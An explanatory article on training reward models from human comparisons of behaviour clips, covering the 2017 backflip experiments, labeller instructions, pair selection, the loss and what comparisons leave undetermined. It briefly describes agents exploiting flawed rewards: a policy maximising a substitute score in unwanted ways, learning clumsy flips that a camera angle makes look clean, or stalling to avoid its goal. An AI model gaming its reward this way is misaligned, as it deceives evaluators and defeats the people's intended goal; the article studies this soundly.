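# Learning reward functions from human comparisons, and using human judgement as the reference when testing deep networks

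## Reward functions, comparisons and the two uses of human judgement

Learning a reward function from human comparisons is a way to train a machine learning system whose goal nobody has managed to write as a formula. People look at two short samples of the system's behaviour and say which is better. A neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers tuned in training) learns from these answers to score behaviour roughly as the people would, and a second network learns to behave in ways that score highly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a collaboration between the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind, brought the method to deep networks, which have several layers. In testing, the same kind of human judgement can serve as the expected result for an output when no correct answer is stored.

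### Policy, reward function and reinforcement learning

In one of the 2017 experiments, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper learned to do backflips. The robot's current documentation, the Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, describes a two-dimensional figure with a torso, thigh, leg and foot, joined by three motorized hinges. At each step of the simulation, the controlling program receives 11 numbers (the torso's height and tilt, the three hinge angles and six speeds) and sends back three, the turning force for each motor.

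The *policy* is the network that turns the 11 numbers into the three. Before training, its choices are more or less random. A *reward function* is a rule that scores each step of behaviour, with higher scores for what the designer wants. *Reinforcement learning* trains the policy by trial and error. The policy acts, the reward function scores each step, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions which led to a high total score become more likely. Researchers call the learner the *agent* and whatever it acts in the *environment*, which here is the simulated ground and the robot's own body.

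The same body can learn quite different behaviours under different reward functions. In the simulator's default settings, Hopper earns one point for every step it stays upright, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for using force. It maximises that total by hopping to the right. It cannot learn a backflip under these settings, because a run also ends once the torso tilts by more than 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees.

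Researchers at OpenAI therefore sat down to write a reward function for backflips, and it took them two hours. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gives the code, which in ordinary notation comes to:

reward = b × (1 + 0.3h + 0.1p + 0.05s)

Here b is the speed at which the torso rotates backwards, h is its height, and s is the speed at which it travels backwards. The term p is the sum, over the three hinges, of the motor's force times the hinge's speed, so it is large when the motors push the hinges the way they are already turning. Because b multiplies everything else, a robot that does not rotate gets no reward, however high it jumps. Height has a modest effect. At Hopper's starting height of 1.25 metres, the height term adds 0.375 to the 1, so, ignoring the two smaller terms, a torso that spins equally fast at half that height still gets about 86 per cent as much reward.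 The formula has no term for the landing. The robot did flip with this formula, but OpenAI called the result "a lot less elegant" than the flip it got from comparisons.

To teach a simulated robot to backflip, a person watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the one closer to a backflip. From about 900 of these choices, the robot learned to flip, land upright and flip again. The person spent less than an hour choosing, while the robot went through some 70 hours of simulated experience.

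The backflip is a single example, and the people who judged its elegance had built the method and given the 900 answers themselves, so it is no evidence that a newcomer could have taught the backflip. It does show that the difficulty lay in specifying the reward, since most people can tell a good backflip from a bad one but hardly any could say why the height term should have a weight of 0.3.

### Why not write the goal, demonstrate it, or score it directly?

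A reward function has to work from what the machine can measure. To reward a robot for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, two examples from Christiano and colleagues, the designer would have to express "clean" or "scrambled" as a calculation on sensor readings. A rough substitute is easy to write, but the algorithm then maximises that substitute, and the highest-scoring behaviour may be something nobody wanted. Leike, Krueger and colleagues, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), attribute the difficulty to users often understanding the task only implicitly. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, in *APRIL* (2012), describe a further difficulty in swarm robotics, where many small robots act together. The designer wants something from the swarm as a whole but does not know what reward for a single robot would produce it.

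The obvious alternative is to show the machine what to do. Imitation learning copies a demonstrator's actions, and inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain them. Both usually need someone who can perform the task, and nobody can make Hopper do a backflip by setting its three motor forces many times a second. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, make the same point about robots with more motors than a simple control panel could operate, and about simulated helicopters, which need an expert pilot. Someone who cannot fly the helicopter can still judge how well it flies. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, compare such a spectator to a sports coach, who cannot match the athlete but can still give helpful comments.

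The argument for learning from human judgements depends on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Leike and colleagues state this assumption and point out that it fails when the output is only a yes or a no. Checking such an output is as hard as answering the question, unless the person also receives an explanation they can check. The argument is therefore strong for backflips and weaker for questions whose answer the judge does not know.

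A person can't practically act as the reward function by scoring every step as it happens, because there are too many steps. In the robot experiments of Christiano and colleagues, a 1.5-second clip covers 15 to 60 steps, depending on the task, so 70 hours of experience contains roughly 2.5 to 10 million steps. At one second per score, even the lower figure means 700 hours of work to teach one backflip. Human reactions are also too slow. In one of Knox and Stone's tasks, a simulated car acted about every 150 milliseconds, while they assumed that nobody responds in under 200. They couldn't match a key press to a particular action, so they spread its effect over whatever the car had done between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier.

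Christiano and colleagues instead put a *reward model* between the person and the policy. This network learns a reward function from a limited number of *comparisons*, in each of which a person, the *labeller*, says which of two *clips* is better. Once fitted, the reward model can score every step without further human work. Nine hundred pairs of 1.5-second clips make 45 minutes of footage, about one per cent of the 70 hours the policy went through.

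The 2017 paper set four aims for such a method. It should handle tasks in which people can recognise the desired behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it, let non-experts teach agents, scale to large problems, and need little human feedback. Earlier researchers had made some progress on all of these except scale.

### Predecessors

Statisticians had been turning comparisons into scores for decades. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model, now called the Bradley-Terry model, that turns the difference between two items' scores into the probability that a person prefers one to the other. It suits cases like wine tasting, where people struggle to rank a long list but can usually say which of two glasses they like better. Fitting the model to many such answers gives a score for every wine, and chess ratings are calculated from game results on the same principle.

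In 2009, Knox and Stone introduced TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), a framework in which an agent learns a model of its trainer. A person watched the agent and pressed one key for good and another for bad. The agent learned to predict these presses and took the action with the highest predicted approval. Nine people, at least a quarter of whom could not program, trained it to play Tetris. By the third game it cleared about 66 lines on average, while the other methods in the comparison cleared five or practically none. Most of the trainers stopped giving feedback by the fifth game because they did not think they could get the agent to play any better. The best methods without a human trainer reached hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games.

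Knox and Stone also suspected, but had not tested, that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves. If so, a press of the "good" key would mean something different late in training than it did early on. Comparisons are less affected by this, since the person judges both clips by the standard they hold at that moment.

*Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) used rankings instead of ratings. A robot demonstrates a behaviour and an expert ranks it against earlier ones. The robot uses the rankings to estimate how good other behaviours would be, then builds its next attempt from that estimate. A year later, *APRIL* added a rule for choosing the demonstration whose ranking was expected to help most. It was tested on two small simulated problems, getting an underpowered car up a hill and setting the dose of a cancer drug. After about 15 rankings it matched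 inverse reinforcement learning, which had the advantage of starting from an expert's demonstration. But the expert doing the ranking was a program. In the drug problem, it preferred the treatment that ended with the lower sum of tumour size and toxicity. Such a *simulated labeller*, which answers from a known rule, doesn't make the mistakes people make when they lose concentration or misread a clip, so these results don't show how well the method would work with people.

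In *APRIL* each ranking concerned a whole run. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), used pairs of short clips instead, arguing that these are easier for an expert to assess. In the bicycle-balancing task, each clip showed only a few seconds of riding. They found that the choice of pairs can matter a great deal. In their version of the hill-climbing car, it took more than 500 random pairs to match 50 well-chosen ones. Their expert was again a program. They also assumed that the expert judges each clip by its distance from some ideal policy, and that the simulator can start both clips of a pair from the same chosen state.

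Christiano and colleagues credit Akrour and colleagues for the overall approach and Wilson and colleagues for the clip pairs. They dropped the requirement that both clips start from the same state, so a labeller might see one robot in mid-air and the other on the ground. Akrour and colleagues had dealt with at most four degrees of freedom, or with small discrete problems, and had relied on hand-coded features. Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and agents that played Atari video games from the screen image. Most of their human labellers were contractors who did not know the algorithm. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues, but by their estimate this took less than ten times as much human time, because a clip of a second or two is quick to judge.

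From 2019, researchers at OpenAI applied the method to language models, with labellers comparing texts instead of clips. In the 2019 experiments, on summarising and on continuing a text in a given style, labellers picked the best of four texts. For InstructGPT, a 2022 model meant to follow instructions in general, they ranked four to nine texts at a time. The method, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became a standard stage in training chatbots, including ChatGPT.

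### Training signal and test reference

To test an ordinary program, a tester runs it on an input and compares the output with an expected result. The tester can work out that result in advance for a program that sorts names, but not for one that makes a robot do a backflip, because too many sequences of motor forces produce a good backflip for anyone to list them all.

When Christiano and colleagues evaluated their agents on tasks with a known reward function, such as a game's score, they hid the function from the agent during training and used it afterwards to measure performance. The backflip had no such function, so they stated the goal in plain language, had a person judge how well the behaviour met it, and published videos. In this kind of evaluation, the person's judgement serves as the expected result and is called the *human reference*. When people judge outputs as the network produces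 them, with no answers stored beforehand, the procedure is *run-time human evaluation*. The backflip evaluation was informal. Christiano and colleagues report that the robot flips consistently, but they report no success rate or panel of outside judges.

One person's answer can serve both purposes because it concerns only the behaviour and the goal. A labeller who prefers the left clip doesn't need to know how the network works or how the answer will be used. The researcher can use the answer to adjust a reward model until the left clip scores higher, or to check whether an existing reward model already scores it higher. Christiano and colleagues did both with a single set of comparisons. For each network in their reward model, they held back about 37 per cent of the answers to check the network and fitted it to the rest. If the two clips come from different policies, the same answer is also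 a small piece of evidence about which policy is better.

The two uses of human judgement interfere with each other. An answer used to train a reward model is no longer a fair test of it, so some answers must be held back for testing. Holding answers back does not help if the labeller makes the same mistake every time. For example, if the camera angle makes a clumsy landing look clean, the labeller prefers those flips, the reward model learns to score them highly, and the policy learns to produce them. The same labeller then approves the finished robot's flips because they are filmed from the same angle.

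## Collecting comparisons from people

In the 2017 experiments, a contractor watched two clips on a web page, pressed an arrow key to answer, and got the next pair. Each answer took three to five seconds on average, and each task needed several hundred to several thousand answers. The usefulness of these answers depends on choices that Christiano and colleagues made beforehand, including the length of the clips and the wording of the instructions.

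### Clip length

The clips lasted 1.5 seconds for the robots and 1.7 seconds for the Atari games. The time people took to compare clips grew roughly in proportion to clip length, except with very short clips, where they needed a while just to understand the situation. Christiano and colleagues tried to choose the shortest clips for which this proportion held.

They found that longer clips made each answer more useful but each frame less useful. This is expected, because a labeller who prefers a 60-step clip judges all 60 steps together and doesn't indicate which ones made it better.

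They also tried single-step clips on the robot tasks. The results changed a great deal, and they judged that matching the original performance would have taken significantly more comparisons. The 700 answers in this test came from a simulated labeller, which has the true reward for each frame and needs no context. A person shown a still of a robot in mid-air would also not know which way it was moving. Even 1.7-second clips may be too short for some games. In Q\*bert, the agent never learned to beat the first level from human answers, and Christiano and colleagues suspect that the short clips confused people.

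*SP3O* (2026) analyses the trade-off between clip length and number of pairs mathematically. If a labeller can watch N steps of footage, clips of L steps make N/(2L) pairs, so 6,000 steps yield 3,000 pairs of single steps or 100 pairs of 30-step clips. With single steps, the labeller has to guess what each action will lead to, and collecting more answers does not remove the error in those guesses. Longer clips make the guesses matter less, but they leave fewer pairs, so the estimate is noisier. The best length depends on the task. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports that when people rated single clips of Hopper, 50 steps were too few to judge the behaviour. The study limited clips to 200 steps because much longer clips tend to make reward learning harder.

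### Answer options

The contractors had four keys: left, right, tie and "can't tell". Christiano and colleagues stored each answer with its two clips as a pair of numbers that add up to one:

- left is better: (1, 0)
- right is better: (0, 1)
- tie: (0.5, 0.5)
- can't tell: no entry, and the pair is dropped

A labeller who answers with a tie judges the two clips equally good, and the reward model learns from that judgement, whereas "can't tell" gives it no judgement to learn from. In the pendulum-balancing task, two fallen pendulums counted as a tie, while a pendulum off the edge of the screen often counted as a "can't tell". In Atari games, the simulated labeller fairly often answered with a tie because neither clip contained any scoring. Christiano and colleagues found these ties informative as long as they were not too common.

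Some later researchers discouraged ties. In the human study in *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers could press the space bar for "equal" but were supposed to avoid it. To help with close calls, the screen displayed each clip's true total reward. When the higher-scoring clip looked clumsy, most labellers tended to choose the other one. But a labeller who uses the number to settle a close call passes on part of the reward function, which the method is meant to learn without seeing. The screen also couldn't display this number for a task like the backflip, which has no predefined reward function.

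### Comparisons or scores

A labeller could instead give every clip a score. Christiano and colleagues decided against this mainly because they found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially in the robot tasks. In a separate test of how the two kinds of answer affect learning, a program reported each clip's true total reward, and they fitted the reward model to these totals instead of to comparisons.

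Comparisons worked much better than scores on the robot tasks, even though a total contains more information than a choice between two clips. This is probably because the rewards varied a lot in size, which makes exact totals hard to predict. On Atari, the researchers had already reduced every reward to little more than its sign, so this difficulty did not arise. The two methods gave significantly different results there, but neither was consistently better. The scores came from a program that applied the same standard throughout, which gave them an advantage over scores from a person, whose standards might change partway through.

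In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) had a human labeller watch clips from a learned simulation of a car-racing game and either label single steps as good, neutral or unsafe, or compare two clips. Labelling a step took 1.7 seconds on average, and comparing two clips took 7.1 seconds. Beyond the first 20 minutes of labelling, though, comparisons produced considerably better driving for the same amount of human time.

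Comparisons are not always quicker than ratings. They were quicker in a survey of five people in *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), where choosing the more beautiful of two abstract paintings took 14 seconds and rating one took 25. For representational paintings, the times were 8 and 29 seconds. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), also on paintings, reports median times of 21 to 28 seconds per pair and 12 to 46 seconds per single rating, with enforced minimums of 10 and 5 seconds. For image captions, *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found no significant time saving, because much of the time went on reading the captions. A comparison spares the labeller from deciding on a number, but it requires them to take in two items instead of one.

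### Instructions to labellers

Before judging an Atari game, the contractors had to play it themselves for five minutes, since short clips rarely make clear what a game is about. They then had to pick the clip in which "better things happen", judging only what they saw and ignoring how many lives the agent had left or which level it had reached. They were to treat an agent that was already dead when the clip began as average play, but a death during the clip as definitely bad.

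For the robots, the instructions were more specific:

| Robot | What to prefer | If roughly tied |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, Walker | The centre of the robot moves to the right | The higher centre |
| Ant | Standing upright or, failing that, a higher centre | Faster movement to the right |
| Swimmer, Cheetah | Fastest movement to the right | – |
| Reacher | The arm's green dot stays close to the red dot | – |
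| Pendulum | The pendulum points roughly up | – |
| Double pendulum | Both pendulums point roughly up, with the cart near the centre | – |

These rules are already close to reward functions in words. The one for Reacher also constrains the shape of the formula, because it ranks being near the target for half the clip and far away for the other half below staying at a middling distance throughout. If the reward for each step were minus the distance, an arm that spent half the clip at distance 0 and half at distance 2 would score the same as one that stayed at distance 1. To rank the first arm lower, the penalty must grow faster than the distance. With minus the square of the distance, for instance, the first arm averages −2 per step and the second −1.

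In the driving game Enduro, the agent's behaviour depended heavily on the instructions given to contractors. For the ordinary version, they were told to favour passing as many cars as possible. For a second version, they were told to favour staying level with the other cars, and the agent learned to do that for much of the time.

The experiments on standard robot tasks show that people can convey a goal that someone else has already stated in a sentence or two. They are weaker evidence that people can convey goals nobody has put into words. Later studies kept the format. In *S-EPOA* (2024), the labellers were the paper's own authors, and they judged 1.5-second clips by similar rules: for Walker, they preferred the clip where it was upright, then the one where it moved faster, and, if the speeds were similar, the one where it covered more distance.

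Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether instructions change labellers' answers when the goal stays the same. In their driving game, a vehicle loses 1 point for every move and gains 1 for each coin and 50 for reaching the goal. One clip may earn more points than another but show worse decisions, for example if the vehicle picks up coins while heading away from the goal. A labeller who adds up points will choose that clip, while one who judges the driving will choose the other.

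They found that training people to use one of these standards brought their choices close to it, whichever standard it was. Changing only the wording of the question also had an effect, but it was significant only for some standards and settings. When trained labellers moved on to a new game, their choices no longer fitted one of the standards at all, perhaps because applying it was too tiring. The 2017 instruction to judge only what happens in the clip steers people towards adding up points, which the reward model also assumes they do.

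### Choosing the pairs

Many pairs of clips would give the reward model no new information. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different random samples of the same answers. They drew ten times as many pairs as they needed, used each model to predict the labeller's choice, and sent the labeller the pairs on which the predictions varied most. If the three models give the left clip a 90, 50 and 10 per cent chance of winning, the pair ranks high. If all three give it a 50 per cent chance, the pair ranks at the bottom because the predictions are identical, even though they favour neither clip.

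Christiano and colleagues' rule for choosing pairs sometimes worked worse than choosing them at random. They called the rule a crude approximation and suggested choosing pairs by the expected value of the answer instead. Two years later, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, still listed choosing pairs as an important research challenge.

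Many newer methods estimate how much an answer would reduce uncertainty about the reward function:

information gain = H(w) − E[H(w | answer)]

Here w is the unknown reward function, H measures uncertainty in bits, and E is the average over the possible answers. Suppose eight reward functions are equally likely, which is three bits of uncertainty, and the labeller makes no mistakes. If four of them favour the left clip in a pair and four favour the right, the labeller's answer rules out half of them and gains one bit of information. If all eight favour the left clip, the answer rules out none of them and gains no information.

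The formula can only choose among the pairs available, so *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) generates new ones. It samples several reward functions that fit the answers so far, works out the best behaviour under each, and picks the two behaviours whose comparison would be most informative. It also changes the surroundings, for example by turning a grass path into gravel, to find a setting in which the reward functions lead to visibly different behaviour.

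In the user study, 25 people answered six questions per task with each of three methods. The table below gives the median correlation between the learned reward and the true one, where 1 is perfect.

| Method | Carrying a cup over a table | Delivery route |
|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Random behaviour in random surroundings | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Behaviour from the current best guess, after the 2017 method | 0.51 | 0.38 |

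All these differences in CRED's favour were significant except the one between 0.97 and 0.75. Participants also found its pairs easier to judge, with a median of 6 out of 7 against 4.5 and 5. But Tung and colleagues told the participants what to prefer, such as keeping the cup away from electronics, and the reward was a weighted sum of four or five features chosen in advance. Six answers are more informative when there are only a few weights to find. The reward models of 2017, by contrast, had to learn from screen images or from all of a robot's measurements.

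*Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) reports that, in a simulated human–robot system, random pairs needed 958 answers to reduce the error in predicted preferences to 10 per cent, pairs chosen by information gain needed 563, and pairs chosen by a newer rule called Boundary Lookahead needed 413. As the number of features grew, however, information gain lost its advantage, and at the highest number tested it needed more answers than random choice.

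In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found little or no benefit from active selection for language models, although each round took about 20 times as long. They tested models of up to seven billion parameters, with AI judges in place of people. Their selection rule was also quite different from the 2017 one, because it favoured pairs in which the model already rated one answer far above the other. The result is a reason to include random choice in any comparison of selection methods, but it doesn't rule out the other methods.

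Labellers can also help choose which behaviours to compare. The interface in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lets people explore many behaviours at once and compare groups of them, with suggestions from the algorithm. After 21 minutes of labelling, the resulting policies earned 61 per cent more reward on average than policies trained on ordinary pairwise comparisons, and were better in seven of ten sessions.

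In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot first learns from demonstrations and identifies what the demonstrator neglected, such as the distance between a coffee mug and a bystander. It then shows pairs that differ in that respect, with an explanation asking the person to concentrate on it. In a study with 12 people, the targeted pairs and the explanation each improved the learned reward, and the explanation made answering easier. Some participants disliked attending to one thing at a time, and simulations showed a drawback to it. When there was a single neglected feature, the benefit of the explanation peaked after a few questions and then declined, because the answers gave no information about how to weigh that feature against the others.

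### When to ask

Christiano and colleagues collected many of their answers before the agent had learned anything. For the robots, a quarter of all comparisons came from clips of an untrained policy, which makes 175 in a run with 700. For Atari it was 500 out of 5,500. After that, the labelling rate fell as training went on. For the robots, the rate after T steps, as a share of the starting rate, was:

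2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000)

The rate at which people are asked for comparisons falls to half its initial value after two million steps, a quarter after six million and a tenth after 18 million. Atari follows the same pattern, but the rate reaches half after five million steps. The early answers give the policy a usable reward model to start from, and the later ones cover behaviour that the untrained policy never produced.

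When people made the comparisons, the schedule was only approximate. Contractors signed up for time slots and worked at uneven rates, so a burst of answers could cover a narrow range of behaviour. On Hopper, one contractor did not follow the schedule, and Christiano and colleagues blame this for the robot's irregular progress.

### Graded answers and reasons

A plain comparison contains almost no information about how much better one clip is than the other. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) measures this using 31,854 comparisons in which 25 people chose which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. An answer carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer and 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size, because people took 2.2 seconds on average for ties and 1.4 seconds for the largest differences. That is still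 little information, but recording it requires no extra effort from the labeller.

A direct way to learn how strongly someone prefers one clip to another is to ask them. In *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Wong and Lin (2020) let the labeller answer with any number from 0 to 1 instead of choosing left, right or tie, and their simulated robots earned higher rewards. But their simulated labeller based the strength of a preference only on the reward of the better clip, not on the difference between the two. Its answers therefore contained something like an absolute score, which may have contributed as much to the improvement as the graded answers did.

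Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, used human judgements of chatbot answers on a seven-level scale from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". They learned six cut-off points from the data, whereas earlier methods fixed by hand how large a score difference each level should stand for. A difference above the highest cut-off predicts "significantly better". On a standard benchmark, one of their reward models made 282 errors, against 433 for a model that had learned only which answer was better. The learned cut-offs beat the hand-set methods less consistently, with the best average in three of six combinations of model and dataset. On new examples, the main version predicted the exact level 30 per cent of the time and came within one level 73 per cent of the time.

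A labeller can also give a reason. In the car-racing study, Kazantzidis and colleagues had the labeller mark whether each clip was safe, meaning that the car stayed off the grass, and choose between them only if both were. When safety decided the matter, they recorded the answer as (1, 0). An ordinary preference counted as only (0.75, 0.25). The extra question took little time:

| Answer | Seconds per answer | Answers for the best model | Total minutes |
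|---|---|---|---|
| Label for one step | 1.7 | 2,205 | 61 |
| Left or right | 7.1 | 500 | 59 |
| Left, right or tie | 7.4 | 500 | 62 |
| Preference with safety reason | 7.9 | 500 | 66 |

When the comparisons came with reasons, the car spent significantly less time on the grass, but it drove more slowly through bends and scored lower. The method was robust to mistakes about which of two safe clips was better, even when 60 per cent of those answers were random. Mistakes about safety did far more damage, and the benefit disappeared when more than 15 per cent of the safety answers were wrong.

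Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, had labellers tag 350 comparisons with reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path", and trained the reward model to predict the tags as well as the choice. Three people then judged the resulting robot routes without knowing which method had produced them. At the lower of two settings for the weight of the learned reward, they preferred the robot's route 65 per cent of the time with reasons and 33 per cent without. However, with a simple penalty on large or abruptly changing rewards instead of reasons, the figure was 68 per cent. At the higher setting, it was 82 per cent with the penalty, 67 with reasons and 80 with both.

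## Fitting a reward function to the comparisons

A comparison records which of two clips the labeller preferred, but training the policy requires a reward for every step. The reward model therefore gives each step a provisional reward, and a formula uses these rewards to predict the labeller's answer. Training then adjusts the reward model to improve poor predictions.

### From rewards to a predicted answer

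Let r̂(o, a) be the model's estimate of the reward for a step in which the agent observes o and takes action a. (For Atari, the estimate depends on the last four screen images instead.) The score R of a clip with k steps is the sum:

R = r̂(o₁, a₁) + r̂(o₂, a₂) + … + r̂(oₖ, aₖ)

The Bradley-Terry model converts two scores into the probability that the labeller picks the left clip:

P(left) = exp(R_left) / (exp(R_left) + exp(R_right))

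Here exp(R) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power R. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. If the left clip scores 1.0 and the right clip 0, the probability is 2.718 / (2.718 + 1), or 0.731. Scores of 6.0 and 5.0 give the same result, because only the difference matters. The sum gives every step the same weight. Christiano and colleagues note that this treats the labeller as indifferent to when things happen within a clip, and that giving later steps less weight would also have been reasonable.

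As the difference in scores grows, this probability approaches 1. But people sometimes press the wrong key, even on easy pairs. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10 per cent chance that the labeller answers at random, which is an assumption and not a measured error rate. Half of the random answers would favour the left clip, so the probability becomes:

P′(left) = 0.9 × P(left) + 0.05

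In the example, 0.731 becomes 0.708. However large the difference, P′ cannot rise above 0.95 or fall below 0.05.

### The loss

Training needs a measure of how poor a prediction was. The *cross-entropy loss* for one comparison is:

loss = −μ_left × ln P′(left) − μ_right × ln P′(right)

The two μ values are the stored answer, such as (1, 0) for "left is better", and ln is the natural logarithm. If the labeller picks the left clip, which had a predicted probability of 0.708, the loss is −ln 0.708, or 0.35. If the labeller picks the right clip, the loss is −ln 0.292, or 1.23. For a tie, the loss is the average of the two, 0.79, and it is lowest when both clips have the same score. Training adjusts the reward function to minimise the total loss over all the comparisons.

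The random-answer assumption matters most when the model is confident and the labeller disagrees:

| Difference in scores | P | P′ | Loss with P if the labeller disagrees | Loss with P′ if the labeller disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.708 | 1.31 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.944 | 5.01 | 2.88 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.950 | 10.00 | 2.99 |

With the plain formula, the loss keeps growing with the difference, so one labelling mistake on an obvious pair can outweigh many correct answers, but under the assumption the loss levels off just below 3. A comparison's effect on the reward model depends on how steeply the loss changes, and at a difference of 10 the assumption makes that effect about 1,200 times weaker. The drawback is that the correction is just as weak when the labeller is right and the model is confidently wrong.

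When a labeller prefers one clip to another, training raises the reward of every step in the preferred clip and lowers the reward of every step in the other. Suppose a labeller prefers a clip with a flip and a stumble to a clip with a hop and a stumble. The reward for the flip rises and the reward for the hop falls, but the reward for the stumble hardly changes because it appears in both clips. Over many comparisons, the model can learn which steps affect which clip is preferred, even though labellers never mark individual steps.

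Reward models for chatbots use the same loss, usually without the random-answer assumption. As Afsharrad and colleagues describe it, the model gives one score to a whole answer y to a prompt x, so each answer is in effect a one-step clip.

### Guarding against a poor fit

The reward model for the robots had two layers of 64 units, with more than 4,000 weights between those layers alone, and only 700 answers to learn from. A network of that size can memorise the answers without learning anything that holds for new clips. To discourage this, Christiano and colleagues added a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, known as *ℓ2 regularisation*. They adjusted its strength to keep the loss on the held-back answers between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training answers. A higher ratio suggests memorising, while a ratio close to 1 suggests that the penalty is limiting what the network learns.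 On some tasks, including Atari, they also used *dropout*, which switches off a random selection of units at each training step.

The reward was the average output of the same three networks they used to choose pairs of clips, a group called an *ensemble*. Each network had learned from a different sample of the answers, so averaging reduces the effect of a quirk in any one sample. They rescaled each network's output before averaging, because networks can make similar predictions from rewards with different zero points, and one with unusually large rewards would dominate the average. They then rescaled the result to have an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari. On Atari, this let them keep the reinforcement learning settings they used with the real reward.

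Christiano and colleagues report that the ensemble, the regularisation and the random-answer assumption helped in early experiments. In later tests, they replaced the ensemble with a single network in some runs and dropped the ℓ2 penalty in others. Their discussion focuses on other changes, such as collecting all the answers at the start, and draws no conclusion about these two. The single-network runs are also hard to interpret because, without disagreement between networks to guide the choice, pairs had to be chosen at random as well. All the tests used a simulated labeller that made no mistakes, whereas averaging and regularisation probably help more when some answers are wrong. The tests did not cover the random-answer assumption, which is of little use when no answers are random.

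### What comparisons leave open

Anything that changes both scores by the same amount drops out of the formula. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, show that this can reverse the goal of a task. Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point for each step on a road and 2 for each step on brick, and the run ends when it reaches its destination. Now add 2 points to every step:

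| | Original reward | 2 added to every step |
|---|---|---|
| Clip with 3 road steps | −3 | 3 |
| Clip with 1 road step and 2 brick steps | −5 | 1 |
| Probability of preferring the first clip (plain formula) | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Full run, destination reached in 5 road steps | −5 | 5 |
| Full run, destination reached in 20 road steps | −20 | 20 |

Both reward functions fit any set of answers about three-step clips equally well. But the original makes the van hurry, while the altered one makes it stay away from its destination as long as possible. If every run had the same length, every policy would get the same extra points, so they would make no difference.

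Christiano and colleagues avoided runs of variable length. When a robot fell over, the run continued and the robot received a penalty, which the reward model had to learn. In Atari, they still reset the game when it ended, but the agent wasn't told about this or about losing a life, so it experienced one continuous run. They explain that an ending reveals something about the task. If a run stops whenever the robot falls, an agent with positive rewards has a reason to stay upright even if no labeller asked for it. Knox and colleagues suggest that fixed-length runs became common partly because the standard method does badly without them. In their own grid games with variable endings, it performed extremely badly until they extended clips past the end of a run, with a reward of zero for each extra step. Adding a constant to the reward for each real step then changes the total for a clip that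 ends early by less than the total for one that doesn't, so the constant no longer cancels out when the two are compared.

Reward functions for chatbots have a similar problem. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, points out that adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt leaves every comparison between answers to the same prompt unchanged. So an answer about cooking that scores 5 isn't necessarily better than an answer about tax that scores 3. This does no harm when a policy only has to choose among answers to one prompt. For methods that also use the overall level of the reward, the textbook subtracts a reference policy's value, which cancels the constants.

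More data cannot close such a gap. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) call a reward function *partially identifiable* if other functions would fit even an infinite amount of data equally well, and they work out what each kind of data leaves undetermined. If people's answers follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, comparisons of all possible clips determine the reward of every step that can occur. The ambiguity in the van example disappears here because the proof includes comparisons between clips of different lengths, even a single step against an empty clip, and adding 2 points to every step changes those comparisons. They leave the effect of limits on clip length to future work.

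Comparisons of whole runs narrow down the reward function less than comparisons of clips do. For example, adding 5 points when the agent reaches the top of a ladder and subtracting them when it leaves does not change the total for a run that starts and ends elsewhere, provided later rewards are not discounted. Adjustments of this kind, known as *potential shaping*, do not change which policy is best. But the ladder adjustment can change the score of a clip that ends at the top of the ladder, so comparisons of clips can detect it.

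Skalse and colleagues also prove that answers with this kind of error contain more information than perfect ones. If a labeller picks the better clip 73 per cent of the time, that clip's score is 1 higher than the other's. If they pick it 88 per cent of the time, the difference is 2. A labeller who never errs would pick the better clip every time in both cases, so the answers would give only the order of the clips. The order may not be enough to choose between actions when their outcomes depend on chance. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a safe action earns 0 points, while a risky one has equal chances of losing 10 points and winning a prize. The risk is worth taking if the prize is 11 points, but not if it is 9. A perfect labeller would give the same answers in both cases, preferring winning to safety and safety to losing.

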